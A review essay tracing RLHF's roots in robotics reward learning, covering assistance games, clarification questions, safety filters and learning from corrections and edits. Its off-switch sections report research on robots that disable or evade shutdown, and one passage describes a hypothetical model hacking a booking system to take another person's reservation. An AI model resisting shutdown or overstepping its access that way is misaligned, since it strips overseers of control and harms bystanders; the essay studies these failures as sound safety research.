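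Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on the ratings and another, using the Bradley-Terry formula, on the pairs. The model trained on ratings estimated translation quality more accurately, and training with it improved the translation system by more than one point of BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a human translation. At least for a few hundred translations, this result contradicts the 2017 paper's advice to prefer comparisons to scores. The group also built a learned reward model for text a year before Ziegler's group did. But Kreutzer and colleagues cite the 2017 paper, so their work can't show that language researchers would have developed such models without it.

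Work on dialogue avoids this problem of timing. Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012), in *Dialog Control via Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a system that listens well, a goal with no obvious measure of success. They had 1,260 conversations between people, each rated from 1 to 7 by two judges. A strict judge might give a 3 where a lenient one gives a 6, so they kept only the order of the ratings and looked for a reward function that reproduced it. When they trained on one judge's ratings and tested against the other's, the rank correlation was 0.200, nearly as high as the 0.211 between the two judges. The system represented each remark by its type, such as a greeting or a question, and ignored the words.

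El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated a whole conversation as a trajectory and learned a reward function from scores. The scores came from a model of the ratings, from 1 to 10, that users gave to 1,734 conversations with an appointment-booking system. In simulated tests, the trained system needed 4.8 turns per conversation, compared with 6.5 for a hand-written one. Predicted satisfaction rose from 8.27 to 8.45, although the trained system was slightly worse at finding a suitable time. They proposed applying the method to human-robot interaction in future work.

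### What common ancestry leaves unexplained

Shared sources explain the formula well. They also account for the use of reinforcement learning on text, which Ziegler and colleagues trace to work from 2015 onwards that used automatic scores for translations and summaries. They are a less convincing explanation for the step in between, in which a system learns a reward function for a long sequence of actions from people's choices and then trains on it.

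Roboticists have an early claim to that step. At a robotics conference 11 years before Christiano's group published, da Silva, Reali Costa and Lima (2006) argued in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation* that comparing two attempts at a task is easier than defining the task. Their simulated robots had to bring victims out of a building, and the method learned from comparisons between two ways of behaving. Each comparison ruled out some combinations of weights for walking, doors and stairs, and the method needed between 3 and 28 comparisons. These came from a formula, not a person, and the researchers did not use the Bradley-Terry model.

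Christiano and colleagues do not cite this paper, but Sugiyama and colleagues discuss it as related work and object that it would require too many judgements from real people. Christiano's group does cite an English-language paper by Sugiyama's team, *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (2012), as well as work by El Asri and her colleagues. The two lines of research were therefore in contact well before 2017, so a strict choice between descent from robotics and parallel development seems artificial.

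The earlier work mainly lacked scale. Da Silva's robots had three features, and El Asri's system distinguished about 80 situations on average, whereas the simulated robots of 2017 had dozens of degrees of freedom. Ziegler and colleagues cited the translation literature but said they were following the 2017 method. They also mentioned a group led by Böhm that was learning a reward function for summaries from human evaluations at the same time. By 2019, at least two teams were applying the idea to text, both after the 2017 results had appeared.

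Reference lists cannot fully settle the matter, because they show what researchers knew when they published, not where they got the idea. Notes and early drafts from the 2017 project would be better evidence. Drafts existed, since Christiano and colleagues thank nine people for reading them. The first two they name, Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, co-wrote El Asri's paper on dialogue. A draft from before those two commented would show whether the project already cited the dialogue work or whether it was added at their suggestion. Evidence for the parallel account would be a proposal from a language group, written before June 2017, to train a neural reward model on people's choices between texts. The papers by Sugiyama's and El Asri's teams come closest, but neither team used a neural network to learn the reward.

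## The view that the interactive part was left behind

Whichever field supplied the mathematics, robotics researchers also modelled a person and a machine working on a task together, with the machine continuing to learn what the person wants. Developers of language models mostly left this idea unused. RLHF kept the scoring of behaviour but confined human judgement to a training stage that ends before anyone uses the product. On this third view, the harmful omission was learning during use. A machine gains from asking questions, accepting corrections and letting people switch it off when it can still learn about its goal, but not when it treats that goal as settled.

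### Two players and one reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined what researchers now call an assistance game. The person and the robot see each other's actions and share one reward, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values.

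This differs from watching people and copying their goals. A robot that watches someone in the morning could infer that they want coffee, but it should make coffee for them, not want coffee itself. Copying also assumes that people act as if the robot weren't there, which is often a poor way to teach it.

The paper illustrates this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that the person prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that infers from this that the preferences are nearly equal will make 50 of each, worth 50.

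Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the usual way of training robots as a restricted version of the game. The person and the robot both act in a learning phase, and then the robot acts alone in a deployment phase, where it gets no more evidence about θ. The best it can do then is maximize its average estimate of the reward. RLHF has much the same structure. Developers can repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons, as Ziegler's group recommended, but within each round the reward model serves as the goal.

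### What a question is worth

Suppose a user asks an assistant to "clean up" a report. The assistant gives a probability of 60% to goal A, correcting the grammar, and 40% to goal B, cutting the length. Doing the right thing is worth 1 and doing the wrong thing is worth −1. If the assistant acts on its best guess, the expected value is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

If it asks first, at a cost of 0.3 for the user's time, and the user answers correctly, the value is

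1 − 0.3 = 0.7

In the 60/40 case, asking is better whenever the penalty for asking is below 0.8. If the assistant instead gives goal A a probability of 95%, acting at once is worth 0.9 and asking is still worth 0.7, so it should act without asking. Asking is also less valuable when users sometimes answer incorrectly. In the 60/40 case, it is worth 0.5 if they answer correctly only 90% of the time.

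A fixed estimate never leads to this calculation because it replaces the 60/40 split with goal A. Asking a question then seems to lose 0.3 and gain nothing. A model trained with RLHF can still learn to ask questions if annotators preferred answers that included them, but the training doesn't require it to compare the loss from asking a particular question with the loss from making a particular mistake.

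*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that makes this comparison. A language model lists things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each possible question, the system simulates the answers that users with those intentions would give and estimates how much those answers would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

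On a test of planning household tasks, the system satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask for clarification, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. Language models played the users, so the test doesn't show how people would respond.

Longer reasoning alone did not produce the same behaviour. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 rarely asked for clarification even when instructions to place a piece were ambiguous.

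### Dragan's diagnosis

Anca Dragan worked on assistance games before she moved to Google DeepMind. In the abstract of a talk, *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*, she attributes failures of learned rewards to confounding variables that are easier to learn than what people value, and to misinterpreted human feedback.

*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives emojis as an example of a confounding variable. People like some answers that contain a few emojis, so the reward model gives emojis a positive weight, and the language model then puts them everywhere. The feedback doesn't show whether people liked the emojis or something else about those answers.

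*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a similar case in robotics. A designer writes a reward function that sends a robot to a pot of gold and favours dirt paths. She forgets about lava, so the robot drives through it. The paper proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what she wants. The robot should give equal probability to reward functions that would produce similar behaviour in the environment she had in mind, including one that penalizes lava heavily.

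Dragan says RLHF goes wrong here by jumping to "a point estimate of the reward function", and that keeping a full distribution over possible rewards would deal with such spurious correlations. But if the system just averages the possible rewards, it has a fixed estimate again. The distribution helps only if the system acts on the uncertainty, for example by asking a question or by avoiding options that score well under some of the possible rewards and badly under others.

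Misinterpreted feedback is harder to fix. Dragan imagines a user who asks for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The model hacks the booking system to replace someone else's reservation, and the user, who sees only a confirmed booking, gives it a thumbs up. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a robot watches someone buy peanuts but is wrong about which packets the shopper was choosing between, so it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In the most extreme case, this kind of error moves the robot's estimate towards the opposite of the true reward.

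Dragan acknowledges that keeping a distribution over rewards does not solve this problem, because systematically biased feedback still leads to wrong conclusions. Her diagnosis therefore only partly supports the third view. Developers lost something useful when they discarded uncertainty about the reward, but an assistance game with a poor model of the person would also lead to wrong inferences from the thumbs up.

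### The off switch

The best-known argument for uncertainty concerns shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot with a plan whose value to the person is U. The robot can carry out the plan without waiting for the person, announce it and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person can let it continue or switch it off.

They proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person is rational, meaning that they switch the robot off exactly when U is negative. Waiting is strictly better if the robot considers both positive and negative values of U possible. Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 1 and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6, a gain of 0.4, because the person allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

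People make mistakes, which weakens the robot's incentive to wait. In a simplified version where the person makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth 0.6 − p, so the robot should wait only if p is below 40%. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan should wait only if p is below 5%, and a robot that is certain should not wait for anyone who ever makes a mistake. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They used a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and found the same trade-off.

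A machine that treated a fixed reward model as exact would be like a robot that is certain of its objective. Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't choose useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

A more serious objection is that the theorem assumes the robot has a correct model of what the person might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the model is wrong. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A programming error has a 10% chance of having reversed a sign, so that the robot values the gamble at 2 or 54. The faulty robot takes the gamble whatever the person says, and ignores an order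 to shut down because it values stopping at 0.

The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the person's average result by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever strategy the person uses. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the person can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting down any robot that disobeys. But this fails if the faulty robot can avoid situations in which the person can give the shutdown order.

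Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small, verified component rather than on the whole model of the person's wishes. The objection is strong because people need an off switch most when the rest of the design has failed. *The Off-Switch Game* left the problem of wrong models to future work. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) similarly found that a robot with the wrong model of a person's preferences can become overconfident and obey less than it should.

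Later work narrowed the theorem further. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a machine may benefit from disabling its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if each of them sees only part of the situation. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), uncertainty is necessary for a machine to leave its off switch alone when people are not fully rational. This does not show that uncertainty is enough. Developers who chose fixed reward models therefore gave up a useful incentive, but not a guarantee that people could stop the machine.

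### From safety under contact to safety in text

The oldest concern in pHRI is keeping a robot from hurting the person it touches. Impedance control reduces the danger by making the arm yield when someone pushes it. A safety filter intervenes earlier. It lets another controller choose the actions and changes one only when the system would otherwise reach a state from which it could no longer avoid harm.

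Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, describe a fallback policy, a monitor, and an intervention rule. The fallback policy ignores the task and acts only to prevent harm. The monitor checks whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action. If it would not, the intervention rule replaces the action with a safe one.

A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 75 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second. When the car is 110 metres from stopped traffic, one more second at that speed would leave 80 metres, so the filter allows it. At 100 metres, one more second would leave only 70 metres, so the filter brakes now, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

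To generalize this, Bajcsy and Fisac define the safety value of a state z as

V(z) = max over the machine's policies, min over the person's behaviour, of the smallest safety margin ever reached

The margin is negative when harm has occurred. V measures how close the machine and the person come to harm when the machine follows its best plan against the worst thing the person might do. A state is safe if V is zero or more. This treats people's needs differently from their preferences. In RLHF, a high score for helpfulness can outweigh a low score for safety, but here the machine must satisfy the safety constraint whatever the reward.

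In Bajcsy and Fisac's text example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. "Take a bowl" is harmless advice at that moment, but the child might choose a metal bowl and later put it in the microwave. A filter would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the conversation starts in a safe state and the monitor is accurate, such a filter keeps the conversation out of every state the AI would judge harmful. The guarantee holds only while the child's behaviour stays within the range the AI predicted. If that range includes everything a child could conceivably do, the chatbot may become too cautious to be useful. The guarantee also doesn't cover harms the AI doesn't recognize.

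In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, turned this proposal into a working system called ReGuard. They trained a small language model (one billion parameters) to predict how close a sequence of actions would come to failure and to choose safer ones. In the main test, ReGuard received a text description of a simulated road and steered a car around obstacles. They compared it with general-purpose models instructed to keep the car safe, and with a filter that had direct access to the car's true position.

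| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with the true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

These general models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 used little of its reasoning ability, so the gap may not hold for current systems. ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, recognizing only 56% of the actions from which its recovery would fail.

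Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a common kind of guardrail that flags and blocks dangerous outputs. They trained a version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, on the driving task. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it stopped the simulation when it detected danger, whereas a real car at speed cannot simply stop. The car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. Adding a separate recovery policy helped little, because the classifier looked only one step ahead and flagged danger too late.

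In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart's total under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, compared with five for the model it started from and seven for GPT-4o. Eight carts are too few to show much.

A third test was closer to a chatbot's work because ReGuard could only advise a driver, played by another language model. Its advice raised the share of safe trips from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% when the driver listened only to urgent warnings. ReGuard received the correct manoeuvre in advance, so the test measured its ability to persuade the driver, not its ability to choose the right manoeuvre. It intervened at 62% of the steps in the first case and 72% in the second, which is a lot for a mechanism meant as a last resort.

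There is good evidence that this method came to language models from robotics and control engineering. Bajcsy worked with Losey's group on robots that learn from pushes, and *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya, 2025) starts with robots working alongside people and extends the same approach to language models. Bajcsy and Fisac also cite ISO/TS 15066, the specification for safe contact. But they took the filter itself from control theory, which engineers also apply to aircraft and cars, so the method comes only partly from pHRI.

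The method of Pandya and colleagues also requires simulators that reliably detect when harm has occurred, and these are hard to provide for most conversations. A program can detect a collision or an overspent budget, but no comparable simulator exists for the effects of bad medical advice. Blocking an answer in a chat is also usually safer than blocking an action in a moving car, so filters are more useful for AI agents that act in the world.

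### The case for the simpler method

Developers had practical reasons to leave the interaction out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best pair of strategies in an assistance game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker. This made the problem much simpler, but they warned that it could still be very hard. The planner has to consider every combination of a state of the world and a possible reward, which means a million combinations if there are 1,000 of each. It also has to compute how the probability of each combination would change after every action. Even for one robot arm, Losey and colleagues had to use an approximation so that the arm could respond to pushes in real time.

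*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, by a co-author of an early paper on assistance games, reaches a similar conclusion. By 2022 RLHF had become the standard method, but "in a much cruder form" than the earlier proposals, with no person acting alongside the AI. The co-author thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and that the theory was not very fruitful. Developers also can't simply specify that a large neural network should track several possible goals and update them correctly, because training rewards the network for what it does on the training examples.

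Fixed reward models produced assistants that people wanted to use. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, had 100 million weekly users within a year of its release. Its popularity shows that a product could succeed without solving an assistance game. It does not prove that the product is safe, and Bajcsy and Fisac cite the same figure to ask what protects those users.

The chat format also restores some of the missing interaction, since a user can point out a wrong answer in the next message. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct answers with little effort, their system often determined that asking a question first brought no benefit. The third view is therefore weakest for ordinary chat and strongest for agents that delete files or spend money, where a correction may come too late.

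The argument that assistance games are intractable has also weakened somewhat. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that was trained on an assistance game in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the person and the assistant interact repeatedly.

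Neither result provides a way to train a general-purpose chatbot. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid the full planning problem by looking only one question ahead, but this still takes a lot of computation. With five possible intentions and three candidate questions, the system has to simulate 15 answers, one for each combination, and after each one it has to revise its beliefs and compare possible actions before it replies to the user.

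## Corrections: from pushing an arm to editing a draft

Learning from corrections is the kind of reward learning most closely tied to physical contact. Someone who sees a robot carrying a cup too high can push its arm down, much as someone who dislikes a chatbot's draft can rewrite it. Either way, the machine gets an improved version of its own attempt. Losey and colleagues worked out what a robot can learn from these corrections, and how it can also learn things the person never meant to teach. Researchers who train language models on users' feedback have met the same problem but do not cite the robotics work.

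### From a push to new weights

Losey and colleagues treat the person's reward weights as hidden and each push as evidence about them, as in an assistance game. To let the arm respond in real time, they have the robot plan whole trajectories without assuming future help and keep only its single best estimate of the weights. Dragan, a co-author, later criticized RLHF for relying on a single estimate, but this robot at least keeps revising its estimate during the task. In a small simulation, tracking the probabilities of two possible weights instead reduced normalized regret, the shortfall in reward, only from 0.62 to 0.55.

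When someone pushes the arm, the robot first works out an intended trajectory, which is its planned path bent to pass through the point where the person moved it. It then assumes that the person chose this path because it has a high reward, but also preferred to stay near the plan because bigger changes take more effort:

P(intended path) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(intended) − λ × ‖intended − planned‖²)

Here θ is the list of weights, Φ gives the total of each feature along a path, and λ sets how much the person dislikes effort. To get an actual probability, the robot would have to add up this expression for every path the person might have wanted. Losey and colleagues approximate that sum from the planned path alone, which gives

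log P ≈ θ · (Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)) − λ × ‖intended − planned‖²

The effort term does not contain θ, so it has no influence on which weights fit best. The robot also starts with some confidence in its old weights, which adds a penalty of ‖θ − old weights‖² / 2α for moving away from them. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

new weights = old weights + α × (Φ(intended) − Φ(planned))

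The step size α reflects the initial uncertainty in the robot's weights. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that coactive learning uses essentially the same rule. Their contribution was to derive it from a model of physical interaction and to run it during the task.

Suppose the robot tracks two features, the cup's distance from the table and its tilt, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A person pushes the arm down. On the intended path the distance falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but the cup also tips slightly, so the tilt rises from 0.1 to 0.2. With a step size of 0.5, the weight on distance changes by 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.2, and the weight on tilt changes by 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = +0.05. The robot learns to keep the cup low, as the person wanted, but it also learns to rate a tilted cup slightly higher than an upright one.

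After each update the robot replans its whole path, so it can apply a correction elsewhere. If someone pushes it closer to one table, it will also move closer to the next one. A robot that only bends its path in the direction of the push cannot do this. In a simulation where the person wanted the robot to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, the learning robot avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections, while the path-bending robot needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

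The robot still follows its new path with impedance control, and it replans from the original starting point instead of from wherever the person is holding the arm. If it replanned from the current position, the arm would stop resisting, and the person couldn't feel which way the robot was heading or tell whether it needed another push.

### Updating one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues call the +0.05 change in the example unintended learning. It is hard to avoid because a person moving an arm with seven joints can rarely change one feature without changing others. They address this by assuming that each push is meant to correct a single feature.

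The robot then has to work out which one. In principle, it could calculate how the best path would change if it adjusted each weight in turn, and pick the weight whose effect most resembles the push. This is too slow in real time, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then updates only the weight on the feature that changed most. In the example, distance changed by 0.4 and tilt by 0.1, so the weight on distance still falls by 0.2 and the weight on tilt stays the same. The person can correct the tilt with the next push.

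The rule works only if the features have comparable scales. If the robot measured tilt in degrees and distance in metres, a tilt of 9 degrees would count for more than a drop of 0.4 metres. Even with good scales, the rule can choose wrongly. If someone straightens the cup by 0.1 and accidentally lowers the arm by 0.15, the robot learns only about height.

Losey and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their body. When the robot updated every weight, this person had to correct it at 5.24 time steps on average, partly to undo earlier mistakes. Updating one weight at a time reduced this to 3.56. With a simulated person who made perfect corrections, the two methods performed identically.

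### Two studies with a robot arm

In the first study, ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, worked with a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. The arm made a different mistake in each of three tasks. It tilted the cup in one, carried it too high in another and moved it over a laptop in the third. Each person did every task both with the arm learning from pushes and with it using impedance control alone. The learning arm required significantly less force and less interaction time, and its movements came closer to the desired path.

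Participants also rated the arms on a seven-point scale. The learning arm scored 5.10 for understanding what they wanted and 4.80 for working with them, while the arm under impedance control scored 1.70 and 1.80. The arms did not differ significantly in how easy their responses were to anticipate, with the learning arm scoring 4.70 and the impedance arm 4.90. One participant said that after a hard enough push the arm seemed to "fall into another mode".

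This is good evidence that learning from pushes saves work when the robot already knows which features matter. But the test was favourable. Each task had one unknown weight, all ten participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers chose the goal and showed participants the correct path in advance. The impedance arm had no way of learning, so a large gap in rated understanding is unsurprising.

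The second study, with twelve participants, compared the two update rules. In one task, one weight was wrong, so the arm carried the cup too high but at the right angle. In the other task, both the height and the angle were wrong. When both were wrong, updating one weight at a time produced final weights significantly closer to the correct ones. When only the height was wrong, this method protected the cup's angle better but learned the height less well, possibly because the robot ignored the height change the person intended when a push happened to change the angle most.

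In both tasks, the arm that updated one weight at a time made fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants said they had to undo fewer mistakes. But they did not push less or for a shorter time, and the paths the arm followed were about equally good overall. Updating one weight at a time therefore improved what the robot had learned by the end more clearly than it reduced the person's work. Losey and colleagues suspect that it helps most when a task has many features to correct, but neither study used more than three.

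### Linked corrections and unexplained corrections

Both update rules treat each push as a separate event. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where this fails. Two robot arms are carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet part of a table. A person can comfortably hold only one arm at a time, so they push one arm away from the water, which squeezes the bag, and then move the other arm to relieve the pressure. A robot that learned from the first push alone would infer that the person wants the bag squeezed.

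Their method scores the whole sequence of corrections. For each possible set of weights, it adds up the rewards of the corrected paths, counting recent ones more heavily, and subtracts the effort of all the pushes. It then compares this total with the best total that any sequence of the same length could have reached under those weights. Weights that would make most of the pushes unnecessary are probably not the person's, because people don't usually make an effort for nothing. Finding the best sequence takes a lot of computation, so the robot does that part in advance. In experiments online and with physical robots, the method did better than learning from each correction separately or learning only from the final path.

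The problem is harder when the person cares about something that isn't on the robot's list of features. Suppose the robot's only features are height and tilt, and someone pushes its arm sideways to keep the cup away from a laptop. The push also lowers the arm slightly. Neither update rule can represent the laptop, so the robot wrongly infers that the person wants the cup lower.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot estimates how well its known features explain a correction, and learns less when they explain it badly. For a push, it compares the effort the person made with the least effort that would have produced the same change in those features. If the person pushed with 12 newtons when 2 would have lowered the arm just as much, they were probably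 trying to do something else, so the robot leaves its weights almost unchanged. This keeps it from learning the wrong lesson, but it still can't learn the right one because it has no feature for laptops.

A full probability distribution over the weights would not help, because it covers only combinations of the features on the list.

### Learning from edits to text

An edited draft resembles an intended trajectory but has the advantage of being complete, so the machine doesn't have to fill in the rest.

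Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a simple way to use corrections. After choosing the better of two answers, annotators could edit it themselves or prompt the model to revise it. Some of the training data therefore ranked three answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. This turns a correction into ordinary comparisons, which developers can use to train a reward model or in DPO. However, the annotators were producing training data and did not need the text themselves.

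Gao, Taymanov and colleagues used edits to adapt a writing assistant to one user without retraining the model (*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, 2024). When the user changes a draft substantially, their system prompts GPT-4 to describe the preference that would explain the edit, such as "bullet points, brief", and stores that description with the document. For a new document, the system looks up the descriptions stored with the most similar earlier documents, combines them, and adds the result to the prompt. The user can read and correct these descriptions, which is harder to do with a list of numerical weights.

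They measured success by edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version. Another copy of GPT-4 played the user and had a different preference for each type of document. Across 200 documents, the best versions of the system reduced total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that did not learn.

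The system reduced editing without identifying the preference very accurately. In the email test, the version that needed the fewest edits produced a description that best matched the correct document type in only 36% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. In the summary test, the system most often failed when working out the preference from the edit, for instance by missing that the user wanted short sentences. Gao and colleagues also had three people edit 20 outputs to fit a given style. The editors left 60% of the system's texts unchanged, compared with 77% when the assistant had received the correct preference in advance. The result is encouraging, but the test was too small to show how the method would perform with real users, who have preferences of their own.

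*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) notes that an edit can serve as three kinds of data for retraining a model. Developers can train the model to copy the edited text, treat the edited text as preferred to the draft, or train the model to minimize the amount of editing.

Their theory assumes that if the ideal model would produce text B three times as often as text A, a user is three times as likely to change A into B as to change B into A. From this they derive the Bradley-Terry model, with the expected amount of further editing in place of negative reward. An edit therefore passes the same formal test as a push.

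Misra and colleagues also assume that the user turns any draft into the best possible answer with probability at least γ. If the model learns to reproduce the edited texts exactly, its distance from ideal behaviour falls to at most 1 − γ times its previous value. With γ = 0.2, up to 80% of the distance remains after one round, and up to about 11% after ten rounds in which users edit the newest model's drafts. When γ is small, copying the edited texts is a poor strategy because they are still far from what the user wants. Treating them as preferred to the drafts should work better, since this requires only that they be improvements.

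To test this, they simulated thorough users, who corrected everything they disliked, and partial users, who corrected only some of it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on edits from each type and then measured how much editing a thorough user still had to do. The results for summaries, as a fraction of the draft's length, were:

| Training method | Edits from thorough users | Edits from partial users |
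|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Copying the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| DPO, edited text preferred to draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both methods combined | 0.21 | 0.36 |

No way of using edits was reliably best. As the theory predicts, copying worked much better with thorough users, and DPO did better than copying with partial ones. In one case, though, DPO did worse than no training, which the theory does not predict. Misra and colleagues had to trim the output of models trained with DPO, which tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space. For emails, DPO was best or nearly best with both types of user, and the combined method hardly improved on no training with partial users.

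Nothing in the citations suggests that this work came from robotics. Gao and colleagues cite none of the research on physical corrections. Misra and colleagues cite a general 2011 paper on imitation learning and a paper on dialogue that Dragan co-wrote, but not her work on pushes. They also say they know of no earlier theory about edits, which overlooks Shivaswamy and Joachims's guarantees for coactive learning. Those guarantees depend on how much of the gap each correction closes, much as Misra and colleagues' guarantees depend on γ.

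### A guard against unintended learning in text

Editing text avoids the mechanical cause of unintended learning, since typing in one sentence does not disturb the next. But an edit can still change several things at once. Suppose a user who wants only a shorter text cuts a draft from 400 words to 200, and one of the deleted sentences contains a warning. A model trained to prefer the edited version may also learn to leave out warnings, much as the reward model in Dragan's example learned to favour emojis.

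The robot's rule does not carry over directly because it compares changes in a short list of features, and a neural reward model has no such list. In DPO, training on each pair raises the probability of the whole edited text relative to the whole draft, including any accidental differences. With many edits from many users, these differences may cancel out, but consistent ones will not. For example, if shorter drafts usually contain fewer warnings, more data of the same kind will strengthen the link between brevity and fewer warnings.

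The closest equivalent in text comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. Their system, SLIFT, learns from the messages that users send after an answer. It first has the language model split each message into separate points, and then sorts these by their relation to the original task:

- A "fix" is something that every correct answer to the task must satisfy, such as getting a fact right.
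- A "spec" is an optional refinement, such as explaining the idea with an analogy from the kitchen.
- A "null" gives no reliable direction for improving the answer. An unrelated request for a poem is an example.

SLIFT trains the model to make fixes part of its normal behaviour, with a penalty that keeps the rest of its behaviour close to what it was before. A second component, which learns from the specs, reads each new answer and decides whether to leave it alone or suggest a refinement. The system learns nothing positive from the null points, which made up 38% of the points in real users' feedback for one of the two models tested.

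This does a similar job to updating one feature at a time. Losey and colleagues' robot picks the largest change and ignores the rest, while SLIFT can learn from several points in one message and sorts them by meaning instead of size. SLIFT also addresses how widely a correction should apply, a question that hardly arises for a robot doing a single task. Someone who asks for a kitchen analogy once may not want one in every answer.

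Learning too broadly from feedback can do harm. Gao and colleagues inferred one preference from the first five edits and applied it to every later document. For summaries, total edit distance was about 65,000 tokens with this method, compared with about 48,000 without learning. A user who wants a news story told for children does not want the same style for a film review.

Li, Pan and colleagues tested the parts of their guard by removing them one at a time from a 14-billion-parameter model. The full system scored 53.2 on a benchmark of learning from simulated feedback, compared with 49.8 for the untrained model. Sorting each message as a whole, without splitting it into points, lowered the score to 51.3. Training optional refinements into the model's normal behaviour lowered it to 51.1. These differences are modest, and the weakened versions still beat the untrained model. Three standard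 methods that learned from the feedback without sorting it (copying improved answers, DPO and learning from the full message) scored below the untrained model, between 48.4 and 49.3.

The score on a test of following explicit instructions fell most when the second component was trained only on answers that needed refinement, with no examples of answers to leave alone. It dropped from 69.7 to 57.6, about eight points below the untrained model.

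These results show that language models also learn unintended lessons from feedback and that separating the parts of a message helps, but they do not yet show either for edits. A user who writes "too long, and the date is wrong" names the changes they want, but an edit leaves the reader to infer them. The description that Gao and colleagues' system writes could filter out accidental changes, since it might mention length and omit the missing warning, but they did not test whether it does. Li, Pan and colleagues, like the other text researchers, cite no robotics research on corrections, though they do cite a 2024 application of coactive learning to language models.

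In a direct test, researchers would give people drafts with known faults and record what they meant to change in each edit. They could then train one model on the full edits and another on only the intended changes, and count how often people using each model had to restore something they never wanted to lose. This count would correspond to the measure of wrong-direction updates that Losey and colleagues used with the robot arm.

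### When a correction costs no physical effort

Effort does not directly affect the update rule for pushes, because its term drops out of the calculation. But Li, Canberk and colleagues use effort to rule out weights that would make a person's pushes pointless, and Bobu and colleagues use it to detect pushes that the known features cannot explain. Both methods assume that people don't push harder or more often than they need to.

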